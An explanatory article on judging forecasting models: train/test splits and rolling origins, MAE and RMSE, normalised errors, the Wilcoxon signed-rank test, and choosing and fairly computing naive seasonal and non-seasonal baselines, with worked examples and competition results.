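# Naive baselines, normalised RMSE and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in judging forecasting models

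## Series, forecasts and forecast errors

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with the values that later occurred, usually to decide whether a model is worth using in place of something simpler. For example, a retailer that orders stock by looking at last year's sales will want to know whether a forecasting model would do better, and whether it would do so across the whole range of products rather than on a few by chance. Answering that requires a naive baseline (a forecast from a very simple rule), a way to put the errors for high-selling and low-selling products on one scale, and a statistical test.

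A *series* is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the monthly sales of one product. A *panel* is the collection of series on which someone compares forecasting methods. A method can rank very differently on a panel than on a single series. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of data from an online marketplace, scored forecasting methods on a panel of 1,887 series, one for each buyer, and also on the aggregate series. The method the business already used in production came 2nd of 19 on the aggregate and 23rd of 25 on the individual buyers.

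### Origins, horizons and test periods

Every forecast has an *origin*, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and a *horizon*, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tests forecasting methods on 101 monthly economic series. Each method was given the 240 months up to December 2024 and had to forecast the next 18, to June 2026, so the origin is December 2024 and the horizon is 18 months. The 240 months are the *training period*, from which a model learns, and the 18 months are the *test period*, on which the evaluators score it.

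The training and test periods have to be kept separate because a close fit to old data is easy to get. According to teaching slides from DHIS2, a health-information platform, a model with enough parameters can always fit its training data perfectly, which does not mean that it will forecast well. The split also has to be chronological, and the model must not use anything from after the forecast origin, even indirectly. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, illustrate the effect of such indirect use with a simulated random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, so that no forecast can beat repeating the last value. Their model separated the series into fast and slow components and then forecast each one. When they separated the whole series at once, test period included, the model's typical error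 was 3.12, against 3.46 for repeating the last value, so it appeared to beat the best possible forecast. When they redid the separation at each origin, using only past data, the error rose to 5.65.

With a *fixed origin*, the forecaster forecasts once, from a single date. This is quick, but the result depends on whatever happened just before and after that date. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a better one. With a *rolling origin*, the forecaster repeats the forecast from successive dates. If the horizon in the economic example were three months, the first origin would be December 2024, with forecasts for January to March 2025, and the second would be January 2025, with forecasts for February to April. The 18 test months would allow 16 origins. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks for comparing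 models, uses a rolling origin for every task.

Each time the origin rolls forward, the forecaster can refit the model or just feed it the new observations. The training period can grow (an expanding window) or keep its length by dropping the oldest data (a rolling window). *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses the whole history. Tashman, whose 2000 review of out-of-sample tests is still the standard reference, complained that researchers had never formally analysed such choices, and that this made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare.

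A model and the baseline it is compared with must be tested with the same set-up. On one seasonal monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues found that the last-value forecast had an error of 37.10 from a fixed origin, where the forecast is a flat line through the whole test period, and 31.23 from a rolling origin, where it is updated with each new observation. Testing a model with a rolling origin and the last-value forecast with a fixed one would therefore give the model an advantage unrelated to its quality.

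### Measuring the error

The *forecast error* at time *t* is the actual value minus the forecast:

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

Some authors subtract the other way round. The online textbook chapter *Error measures* does so because a positive error then means that the forecast was too high. The sign makes no difference to the two most common summaries, the *mean absolute error* (MAE) and the *root mean squared error* (RMSE). For *n* errors these are

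$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

Take four months of sales and a forecast for each:

| Month | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute errors sum to 20, so the MAE is 20/4 = 5. The squared errors sum to 150 and average 37.5, so the RMSE is √37.5 ≈ 6.12. The RMSE is never below the MAE, and the gap between them widens as the errors become more uneven. Here the second month accounts for half of the total absolute error but two thirds of the total squared error.

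Squaring the errors can also change which forecast is best. For example, a spare part might sell 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 units in five months, and a forecaster must use one number for all five. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. Forecasting 2 gives an RMSE of 3.10 and an MAE of 2.4, while forecasting 0 gives an RMSE of 3.69 and an MAE of 2.0. In general, the mean is the single forecast that minimises RMSE, and the median minimises MAE. The choice of measure hardly matters for symmetric data, where the mean and median coincide, but it can reverse a ranking for skewed data, such as sales with many zeros.

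Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives an example of this using 100,000 simulated days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the true process and always forecast the correct mean, while another, a pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median, not the mean, minimises expected absolute error. When the informed forecaster uses the same knowledge to forecast the median, the average absolute error falls to 0.86.

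An evaluator should therefore announce the measure in advance, or say whether the forecast should be a mean or a median. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods by MAE after training only the proposed method to minimise absolute error and all its competitors to minimise squared error, which is unfair to the competitors. They also cite evidence that in large samples the same methods tend to score best on the various measures, so the problem is probably most serious for small or very skewed panels.

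RMSE remains the usual choice in research. Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of forecasting, statistics, economics and weather journals and found that squared error was the most popular measure overall. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used it. It was less common in business, where 9% of respondents to a 2007 survey he cites used squared error and 36% used absolute error.

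### What an RMSE of 6.12 leaves open

An RMSE of 6.12 is not enough to judge the sales forecast, partly because it has no reference point. If sales in the month before the test period were 100, repeating that figure for all four test months would have given an RMSE of 12.25, so the model has halved the error. But if sales are strongly seasonal and the same four months of the previous year brought 98, 121, 92 and 109, copying those figures would have given an RMSE of 1.58, and the model would not be worth paying for.

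Measures that seem to have a built-in reference point can mislead just as badly. R² here is the share of the variation in the test values that the forecasts account for, and many applied papers treat 0.5 or more as a success. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, generated 200 random walks and used his software to choose among ten machine-learning models for each. The chosen model had an R² above 0.5 in more than nine cases out of ten, with a median of 0.84, although no model can improve on the last value as a forecast of a random walk. The level of such a series is easy to follow, so R² can be high even when the next change is impossible to forecast.

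The RMSE is also in the units of the series, so an RMSE of 6.12 in euros becomes 612 in cents. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that an error of 10 is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1. This doesn't matter when comparing a model with a baseline on a single series, since both errors are in the same units. Across a panel, however, a plain average of RMSEs would depend almost entirely on the products with the largest sales. Sometimes a business wants this, because those products matter most to it, but it should choose that weighting deliberately.

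Then there is luck. Four months are very few, and a forecast can come close four times without any merit. Even sixty months leave a good deal to chance. In Gogas's random walks the test period was 60 months, and the model that the software had properly selected on the training data still had a lower RMSE than the last-value forecast in 21 to 25% of the data sets. If he picked the best of the ten models by their results in the test period itself, the figure rose to 32%. Every one of those wins was a fluke. Real data show a similar gap between being ahead and being demonstrably ahead. On 59 monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition, the selected model had a lower one-month-ahead RMSE than the baseline on 69% of the series, but the lead was statistically significant on only 44%. (Gogas tested each series separately, over time. The signed-rank test looks for a pattern across the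 series of a panel.)

A common procedure for comparing a model with a baseline deals with each of these difficulties in turn:

1. Forecast every series in the panel with the model and with a simple baseline, such as last year's value or the historical mean, from the same origins and over the same horizon, and compute the RMSE of each.
2. Divide both RMSEs by a number that expresses the scale of the series, which gives the *normalised RMSE* (NRMSE).
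3. Subtract the model's NRMSE from the baseline's on each series, and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size, to see whether they favour one side by more than luck would easily explain.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test checks an assumption, called the *null hypothesis*, against the data. Here the null hypothesis is, roughly, that neither method has an advantage, so any difference between them is as likely to favour the model as the baseline. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

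Suppose a model has the lower error on nine series out of ten. If neither method had an advantage, each series would be like the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and in 22 of them at least nine coins show the same side, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. Most researchers would take this as evidence against the null hypothesis, since by convention they call a result *significant* when its p-value is below 0.05. The signed-rank test uses the sizes of the differences as well as the number of wins, but its p-value has the same meaning.

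That calculation assumed that the ten tosses were independent. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* describes the p-value as a measure of how compatible the data are with the hypothesis, given a set of background assumptions. Those assumptions can be false even when the hypothesis is true. For example, if ten products all lost sales in the same recession, their results are not independent in the way the ten tosses were assumed to be.

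A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.02, for example, does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the two methods are equally good. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists this among the severe and widespread misreadings, along with the belief that the p-value is the probability that chance alone produced the data.

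A large p-value does not show that two methods are equally accurate, either. Gogas also simulated series in which one predictor accounted for 30% of the variation in the monthly changes, so a model could truly beat the last value. With 60 test months, it did so significantly in only 36% of the data sets. When the predictor accounted for 5% of the variation, it did so in only 5% of them. On the 101 economic series of Ebrahim and colleagues, an automatic version of ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had an average scaled error of 0.540, and TimesFM-3, a large neural network from Google, had 0.607. Signed-rank tests showed no significant difference between the two. The averages differed partly because TimesFM-3 made very large errors on a few series, and the medians were much closer, at 0.411 and 0.426. The two may be about equally accurate on such data, or 101 series may be too few to tell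 them apart.

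## The naive forecasts and when each is hard to beat

In SAS's *Just how naive are you?*, Michael Gilliland calls the naive forecast the most important model in business forecasting because it shows how much accuracy a company could get at almost no cost. He adds that it should be the worst model a company ever uses, but that the company will probably use worse ones.

How hard a naive forecast is to beat depends on the series. Repeating the latest value is very hard to beat for a share price, but it is a poor way to forecast ice-cream sales six months ahead.

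### Five rules and the series that suit them

In the formulas below, *T* is the forecast origin, *h* is the horizon, and *k* is the number of past cycles in the average. The *season length* *m* is the number of observations in one cycle, which is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern.

| Forecast | Formula for $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ | Shortest history | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | $y_T$ | One observation | Random walk |
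| Drift | $y_T + h\,\dfrac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$ | Two observations | Random walk whose steps have a constant average other than zero |
| Historical mean | $\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t$ | One observation, preferably many | Independent noise around a fixed level |
| Seasonal naive | $y_{T+h-m\lceil h/m\rceil}$ | One cycle | Each value equals the one a cycle earlier, plus noise |
| Seasonal mean | $\dfrac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} y_{T+h-m(\lceil h/m\rceil + j)}$ | One cycle, preferably several | Fixed seasonal pattern plus independent noise |

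In the seasonal formulas, ⌈*h*/*m*⌉ means *h*/*m* rounded up. This is the smallest number of whole cycles back from the target that reaches a month the forecaster has already observed. If the origin is December and the horizon is 14 months, the target is the February after next. Since 14/12 rounds up to 2, the formula goes back 24 months from the target, to the February just past.

The drift formula extends a straight line drawn from the first observation to the last, as the online textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* points out. Names for these forecasts vary by field. Economists often call the last-value forecast a no-change or random-walk forecast, while meteorologists call it *persistence*. Meteorologists also use *climatology* for a forecast from long-run averages, which can mean either the historical mean or the seasonal mean.

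No forecast can beat the last value on a random walk, but the errors from using the last value still grow with the horizon. The value *h* periods ahead is today's value plus *h* unpredictable steps, as *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) explains. The RMSE therefore grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large at four months as at one. If the series is independent noise around a fixed level, today's deviation doesn't help predict tomorrow's. The best forecast is the level itself, which the historical mean estimates, and the RMSE is the same at every horizon.

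Using the historical mean on a random walk increases the error far more than using the last value on independent noise. On independent noise, the last value has an RMSE about 41% above that of the mean. On a random walk with 100 past observations, the historical mean has a one-step RMSE nearly six times that of the last value, and the gap widens as the history gets longer. Beating the historical mean on a wandering series is therefore very weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

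### A worked example with quarterly sales

A shop has two years of quarterly sales and, at the end of the second year, forecasts the third. Sales are strongly seasonal, with a low first quarter and a high fourth, and they grow slightly from year to year.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 140 | |
| Year 2 | 84 | 126 | 104 | 146 | |
| Year 3, actual | 88 | 130 | 110 | 150 | |
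| Last value | 146 | 146 | 146 | 146 | 35.1 |
| Historical mean | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 24.1 |
| Seasonal mean | 82 | 123 | 102 | 143 | 7.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 84 | 126 | 104 | 146 | 4.6 |

Suppose a model forecasts the third year with an RMSE of 10. Its error is 59% below that of the historical mean, and it also easily beats the last value. But its error is higher than that of the seasonal mean and more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast, which simply copies the shop's figures from the year before.

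Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find this kind of mismatch, such as non-seasonal benchmarks used on seasonal series, in leading AI conferences and journals, and even in award-winning papers. They advise using at least the seasonal naive forecast wherever the seasonal pattern is clear.

The drift forecast is the worst here, with an RMSE of 52.5. Its line runs from a first quarter to a fourth quarter, so its slope includes the seasonal rise within the year, and it predicts sales of 184 by the end of year 3. Drift makes more sense on a seasonal series when the forecaster measures it from year to year. Quarterly sales in year 2 were 4, 6, 4 and 6 higher than a year earlier, an average rise of 5. Adding 5 to each seasonal naive forecast gives 89, 131, 109 and 151, with an RMSE of 1.0.

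Enterprise systems have included this *seasonal naive with drift* for decades, according to the marketplace study *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, where it was the production method. Oracle's JD Edwards software lists it as forecasting method 2. A model with an RMSE of 4 would beat all the forecasts in the table but still be much less accurate than this formula, which the shop may already have in its software.

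### Last value or mean

When a series has no seasonal pattern, the choice between the last value and the mean as the forecast depends on how long deviations from the mean persist. The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between values a given number of periods apart, measures this persistence.

Take a *stationary* series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Let its variance be *s*² and its autocorrelation at horizon *h* be *r*. The error of the last-value forecast is the difference between two values of the series, so its mean squared error is

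$$E\left[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2\right] = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

If the forecaster knows the mean of the series, forecasting it gives a mean squared error of *s*². Forecasting the last value gives 2(1 − *r*)*s*², which is lower only if *r* exceeds 1/2. A positive autocorrelation is not enough, because the last value includes its own random deviation, which adds more error than it removes unless a good part of it remains *h* periods later.

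The better baseline can change with the horizon because autocorrelation usually falls as the horizon lengthens. Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting*, calculates when this happens for a series in which each deviation from the mean is a fraction *a* of the previous one plus a new shock. The autocorrelation at horizon *h* is then *a* to the power *h*. It drops to 1/2, where the mean becomes the better baseline, at a horizon of ln 2/ln(1/*a*). This is 3.1 periods for *a* = 0.8 and 13.5 for *a* = 0.95. For monthly data with *a* = 0.8, a forecaster should compare a model with the last value at horizons of up to three months and with the mean beyond that.

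Far beyond the crossover, the RMSE of the last-value forecast levels off at √2 times that of the mean forecast. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) therefore credits a model with useful skill only where its RMSE is below that of both.

There is a better option than switching from one to the other. The forecaster can start from the mean and add only a fraction *w* of the current deviation. The mean squared error is then *s*²(1 − 2*wr* + *w*²), which is lowest when *w* equals *r*. The resulting forecast and its error are

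$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = r\,y_t + (1-r)\,\mu \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = s^2(1-r^2)$$

where μ is the mean of the series. This error is never above *s*². Nor is it ever above 2*s*²(1 − *r*), because 1 − *r*² equals (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*) and 1 + *r* is at most 2. The table gives the RMSE of each forecast as a multiple of *s*.

| Autocorrelation at the horizon | Last value | Mean | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
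| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The combination helps most at the crossover, where its RMSE is 13% below that of either simple forecast. At the ends of the table it adds almost nothing, so the evaluator might as well use the simpler rule.

In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) observed that meteorologists had known this for about 30 years and largely ignored it when checking forecasts. He expected the apparent skill of many operational weather forecasts to fall if evaluators compared them with the combination of climatology and persistence.

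In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) tested naive forecasts on hourly solar radiation data from Ajaccio in Corsica. They used the ratio of measured radiation to the radiation expected under a clear sky, which removes most of the daily cycle. One hour ahead, the last value had an RMSE of 22.1% of average radiation and the combination 21.3%. Ten hours ahead, the figures were 49.3% and 34.8%. A model with an error of 40% at ten hours would therefore beat the last value but not the combination.

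The guarantee that the combination is never worse applies only to squared error. At one hour, the last value had the lower mean absolute error (11.9% against 13.9%). The guarantee also assumes a stationary series with a known mean and autocorrelation. On data recorded every 15 minutes on the Greek island of Tilos, the last value had the lower RMSE one step ahead (13.5% against 19.3%), but a much higher one at 150 minutes (116.9% against 26.0%).

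Some evaluators may object that a forecast with an estimated weight is no longer naive. Voyant and colleagues want a reference method that needs no specialist knowledge, and they prefer a simple method to an elaborate one that is only slightly better, but they also want the most accurate naive method available. In climate research, Knaff and Landsea (1997) built a fairly elaborate baseline in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*. They combined persistence, the recent trend and climatology, and chose the inputs so that the scheme could not be said to involve physical understanding. On that view, a baseline stays naive as long as it contains none of the kind of knowledge that the model is supposed to add.

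On seasonal data, the formula should use the seasonal mean for the target date and the autocorrelation of deviations from the seasonal pattern. Otherwise the season inflates the correlation. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which forecasts weather about four weeks ahead, uses a baseline of this kind, called *damped persistence*. This baseline shrinks the current departure from the normal value for the time of year and adds it to the normal value for the target date.

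Accounting for the season can make a forecast based on historical means much more accurate. *WeatherBench* (2020), a collection of weather data for testing machine-learning models, reports an RMSE of 5.51 degrees for forecasting air temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level with a single long-run mean, and 3.50 with a separate mean for each calendar week. Persistence, which repeats the last observed value, had an RMSE of 4.56 degrees at five days ahead, so an evaluator who had tried only the single mean would have concluded that persistence was the stronger baseline at that horizon.

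### Last year's value or the seasonal mean

Suppose now that a series has a fixed seasonal pattern and independent noise with variance *s*². The seasonal naive forecast copies last year's noise along with last year's pattern, and this year has noise of its own, so the mean squared error is 2*s*². A seasonal mean over *k* cycles reduces the noise in the forecast to *s*²/*k*, which gives a total of

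$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With one cycle of history, the seasonal naive and seasonal mean forecasts are the same. With two cycles, the RMSE of the seasonal naive forecast is 15% higher than that of the seasonal mean, and with five cycles it is 29% higher, since √(2/1.2) ≈ 1.29. The difference never exceeds 41%, however long the history. On a stable seasonal series, a model can therefore beat the seasonal naive forecast by a fair margin just by averaging several cycles, which a spreadsheet can also do.

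In the quarterly example the seasonal naive forecast was better, because sales were growing. If the level rises by *d* each cycle, the seasonal naive forecast is too low by *d* on average. The observations in the seasonal mean are (*k* + 1)/2 cycles old on average, so that forecast is too low by *d*(*k* + 1)/2. Adding the squares of these shortfalls to the errors from noise gives

$$\text{Seasonal naive: } 2s^2 + d^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Seasonal mean: } s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right) + d^2\,\frac{(k+1)^2}{4}$$

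and the seasonal naive forecast has the lower error when

$$d > \frac{2s}{\sqrt{k(k+3)}}$$

For five cycles this works out at 0.32*s*. Yearly growth or decline of about a third of the typical noise is enough to reverse the order, even though a change that small would be hard to see in a chart. A longer history makes the seasonal mean more precise if the series is stable, but it also brings in out-of-date values if the series has changed, so many evaluators will want to limit the mean to the last few cycles.

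A sudden shift in level has a similar effect. If sales moved to a new level exactly one year before the origin, last year's figures all reflect it, but four of the five years in a five-year seasonal mean are from before the shift. The seasonal naive forecast has the lower error if the shift is larger than about 1.1 times *s*. If the shift came only last month, both seasonal forecasts rely on figures from before the shift for most of the year, and the last value may be a better forecast than either, even though it ignores the season.

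Which naive forecast is more accurate varies among epidemic data sets. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the spread of disease, found the seasonal naive forecast competitive on a data set of influenza-like illness and slightly better than persistence on one for the respiratory virus RSV. Persistence was better on its NCHSdeaths and JHUcase data sets, which hold death and case counts. A plausible reason is that influenza and RSV return each winter, while the timing of waves in a new epidemic depends much less on the time of year.

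A sophisticated model also has less to add when the seasonal pattern is regular. According to *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark with 50 recent data sets, large pretrained forecasting models have a significant advantage over the seasonal naive forecast on series whose seasonality is unstable or whose behaviour changes over time. In *SynForecast* (2026), a study of artificial training data, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest error of all the methods on hourly series. A neural network trained only on other data had 2.4 to 5.4 times its error on those series. Some of that gap was due to limited training, since a network trained on the hourly data itself, for 1,000 steps instead of 300, roughly matched the seasonal naive forecast when it had the full history.

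### Computing a baseline fairly

Even a suitable baseline can give a misleading comparison if the evaluator computes it carelessly. The mistakes can favour either the model or the baseline.

The baseline must use the same origin as the model, which is easy to get wrong when the horizon is longer than one cycle. In the 18-month test from December 2024 described earlier, an evaluator who shifts the data 12 rows in a spreadsheet gets the correct seasonal naive forecasts for 2025. But for January to June 2026, the shifted column contains values from January to June 2025, so the baseline uses data that was not available to the model in December 2024. The correct forecast for January 2026 is the value for January 2024.

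The model and the baseline should also have access to the same data, though they need not use all of it. The neural models in *SpatialEpiBench* use only the latest 12 observations, but the benchmark lets the seasonal naive forecast look further back. This is reasonable because a forecaster would have had those older values, and the short input window was a design choice. The seasonal forecast needs a value from the previous cycle, which is missing at early origins, so *SpatialEpiBench* requires that comparisons between seasonal naive and persistence use only origins where both forecasts exist. Otherwise, the two averages would cover different periods, one of which might have been easier to forecast.

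Poor data make the baseline less accurate as well as the model. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) gives forecasting models a simulated history for new solar plants, which have no production records. At one site the simulator overestimated production, so a seasonal naive forecast from the simulated year had the same bias. This is still the right baseline for judging what a model adds at a new plant. A seasonal naive forecast from a year of real measurements would be more accurate, but the plant's operator would not have those measurements yet.

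The baseline should also get new observations as often as the model does, as the earlier figures for fixed and rolling origins showed. In the solar study, a last-value forecast restarted every 15 days from the latest measured output followed the seasons in steps, while one started only once, from the simulated history, stayed flat all year.

More frequent updates do not always make a baseline stronger. In the quarterly example, the last-value forecast from a fixed origin had an RMSE of 35.1. If the forecaster updates it every quarter, the forecasts become 146, 88, 130 and 110, and the RMSE rises to 42.2, because sales alternate between high and low quarters. The seasonal naive forecasts stay the same, since all four come from the previous year. The baseline should still be updated as often as the model, so that both face the same task, whichever of them benefits.

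The season length also needs checking, because software often fills it in automatically. *IND-Eval*, a benchmark of industrial data (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026), uses a season length of 1 for some tasks, including daily electricity and solar series. The seasonal naive forecast is then just the last value, so the baseline for daily electricity use ignores the difference between weekdays and weekends. The seasonal naive and last-value forecasts are also the same when the horizon is exactly one cycle. For daily data with a weekly cycle, for example, both forecasts made on a Monday for the following Monday are that day's value.

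Missing rows can make a seasonal naive forecast use a value from the wrong time of day. Voyant and colleagues removed the night hours from their solar data, which left between 9 and 15 hours a day depending on the time of year, so going back 24 rows would have landed at the wrong time on a different day. They used 13 as a compromise for their scaled error measure, but matching observations by clock time is safer. With real data, the evaluator also has to find the period first, while in simulations it can be known in advance. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the seasonal naive forecast the true period of their simulated series, and they caution that some of their findings on the robustness of the other methods depend on this.

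If a company already has a forecasting method, the method's actual output is the best record of what it can do. According to the marketplace study, errors in benchmarks most often come from re-coded methods that differ subtly from the deployed version.

Murphy describes general agreement that the reported baseline should be the most accurate naive method. *Standard of reference*, a study of day-ahead solar forecasts at 32 sites, explains that a weaker reference exaggerates the model's skill. The evaluator should choose the baseline using the training data rather than pick the winner for each series from the test results. With five naive forecasts and a short test period, one will often be close by luck, as the best of Gogas's ten models was. For non-seasonal series, the main guide is the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, according to *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology,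 persistence, and their optimal convex combination*. Otherwise the evaluator can try the candidates from several earlier forecast origins, or report all of them.

### Overlapping seasons, short histories and outliers

Daily shop sales usually have both a weekly and a yearly pattern, but the seasonal naive formula uses only one season length. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple demand forecasts, suggests following the stronger pattern. If sales vary more by weekday than by month, last Wednesday's sales are the forecast for this Wednesday. If the time of year matters more, the forecast is the average for the same week last year. Averaging the two forecasts is another option.

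The chapter also suggests using a Wednesday from about the same time last year. Going back 364 days, which is exactly 52 weeks, matches the weekday and shifts the date by only a day or two, although holidays that move, such as Easter, will still be in the wrong place. Promotions follow no cycle, so the chapter's simple benchmark for them is the sales from the last promotion.

Short histories rule out some baselines. With eight months of monthly data, neither seasonal forecast can cover the whole of the next year, so the evaluator must use the last value or the historical mean. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), a study of university admissions, found the last value competitive in short samples. It also cites evidence from forecasting competitions that simple benchmarks can rival complex methods when data are few or the series has changed.

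The seasonal naive forecast can be used after one full year of data, well before most seasonal models can. According to *Know your time series*, a seasonal version of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight, needs at least 17 months or nine quarters of data just to fit the model. *Forecasting very short time series* rejects general rules such as "at least 30 observations", because the number needed depends on how noisy the data are and how many parameters the model has. With one or two noisy years, a forecaster can easily see a seasonal pattern that isn't there. The seasonal naive forecast will then copy random ups and downs, and the historical mean will be harder to beat.

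None of the five rules gives a sensible forecast for a new product whose sales are doubling every few months. A practitioner who had faced this problem commented on Gilliland's post, suggesting a baseline from life-cycle models, provided that it used only what was known when the forecast was made.

Finally, the latest observation may be an outlier. Suppose the last figure in the quarterly example had been 246 instead of 146 because of a single bulk order. The RMSE of the last-value forecast would rise from 35.1 to 128.6. The seasonal naive forecast would be far off only in the fourth quarter, but its RMSE would still rise from 4.6 to 48.2. The seasonal mean would have an RMSE of 22.3, less than half as large, and the RMSE of the historical mean would hardly change. A very poor model with an RMSE of 40 would then beat the seasonal naive forecast.

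Rolling origins help, because only some of the forecasts then start from the outlier. Averaging a few recent values also helps. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes moving averages as lying between two extremes: the mean, which uses the whole past, and the last value, which uses only the latest observation. Damped persistence in *Long-Range Distillation* starts from the average of the last seven days, and Gilliland accepts a moving average as a naive forecast.

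The shop could also correct the figure of 246 before forecasting if it already knew about the bulk order. It should then give the model the corrected figure too. If it corrects the figure only after seeing sales return to 150 the following year, the baseline uses information from the test period.

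## What a comparison with a naive forecast shows, and how models have fared

A forecast can have a low error because the forecaster is skilled or because the series is easy to predict, and comparing it with a naive forecast helps to show which. Morlidge's *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast* compared product forecasts from eight businesses with forecasts of industry series from M3, a large forecasting competition. On a common business measure, 100% minus the average percentage error, the median accuracy in M3 was 93%, about double that of the businesses. But a naive forecast that repeated the last value was also about twice as accurate on the M3 series, which were much less volatile, so most of the difference came from the data.

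The comparison also shows how much accuracy a company gains from a more complex model. Suppose using the last value as the forecast gives an average error of 100 units, exponential smoothing 80 and a neural network 78. The network reduces the naive forecast's error by 22%, but exponential smoothing, which is available in any spreadsheet, already reduces it by 20%. The company has to decide whether the remaining two percentage points are worth the cost of building and running the network.

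A poor result can also reveal a mistake in handling the data, such as shifted dates or a wrong season length, so it makes sense to check the data before blaming the model. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, a page of notes for a forecasting leaderboard, says that a pretrained model that loses to the seasonal naive forecast almost certainly has the wrong settings for the series or a data problem. This is too strong as a general rule, because Ebrahim and colleagues found one type of seasonal series in their simulations on which TimesFM-3 lost to the seasonal naive forecast at all four lengths they tried, without any such fault.

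A very large improvement over the naive forecast is just as suspect. If a model's error on a share price is 30% below that of a forecast that repeats the last value, the model has probably used information from after the forecast origin, as in the random-walk example of Hewamalage and colleagues.

### What a win or a loss leaves open

Beating one naive forecast does not mean beating the others, as the quarterly sales example showed. Nor does a win show why the model did better. For example, a sales model that uses weather data may beat the last-value forecast only because it also uses the day of the week. To find out whether the weather data help, the evaluator has to compare the model with a version that leaves them out.

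A forecast can have the lowest error and still be useless. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated products with no sales in about 70% of periods. Forecasting zero every time had a lower scaled absolute error than TimesFM-3 at every series length, but a shop that followed this forecast would never order any stock.

A loss to the naive forecast is just as hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the series is. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, on simulated random walks. Its absolute error was 1.02 times that of using the last value as the forecast, which is close to the best possible result. They then also gave the model a copy of the series, shifted in time so that it revealed the coming values, and the ratio fell only to 0.98. The model now beat the baseline, but it had made almost no use of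 information that allowed a near-perfect forecast.

### Forecasting competitions

The M-competitions, named after their organiser Spyros Makridakis, have compared forecasting methods on shared data since 1982. The first tested 21 methods, mostly on 1,001 economic series (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983, *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*). The third, M3, had 3,003 series. After these three competitions, many forecasters concluded that fairly simple methods, and averages of several methods, were about as accurate as sophisticated ones.

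M4, in 2018, used 100,000 series and gave a more mixed result. Its main naive baseline was *Naive2*, which removes any clear seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. The organisers reported that only one of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Naive2, and none beat a simple average of three exponential-smoothing methods. However, the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, so machine learning clearly helped when combined with a statistical method.

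The gap between naive and leading methods in M4 was moderate. Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the published forecasts on 1,000 of the monthly series, using a combined error measure on which Naive2 scores 1. The best entry scored 0.831, the fairly simple Theta method 0.926 and the seasonal naive forecast 1.161. Most of these series have a trend, which makes last year's value a poor forecast of this year's.

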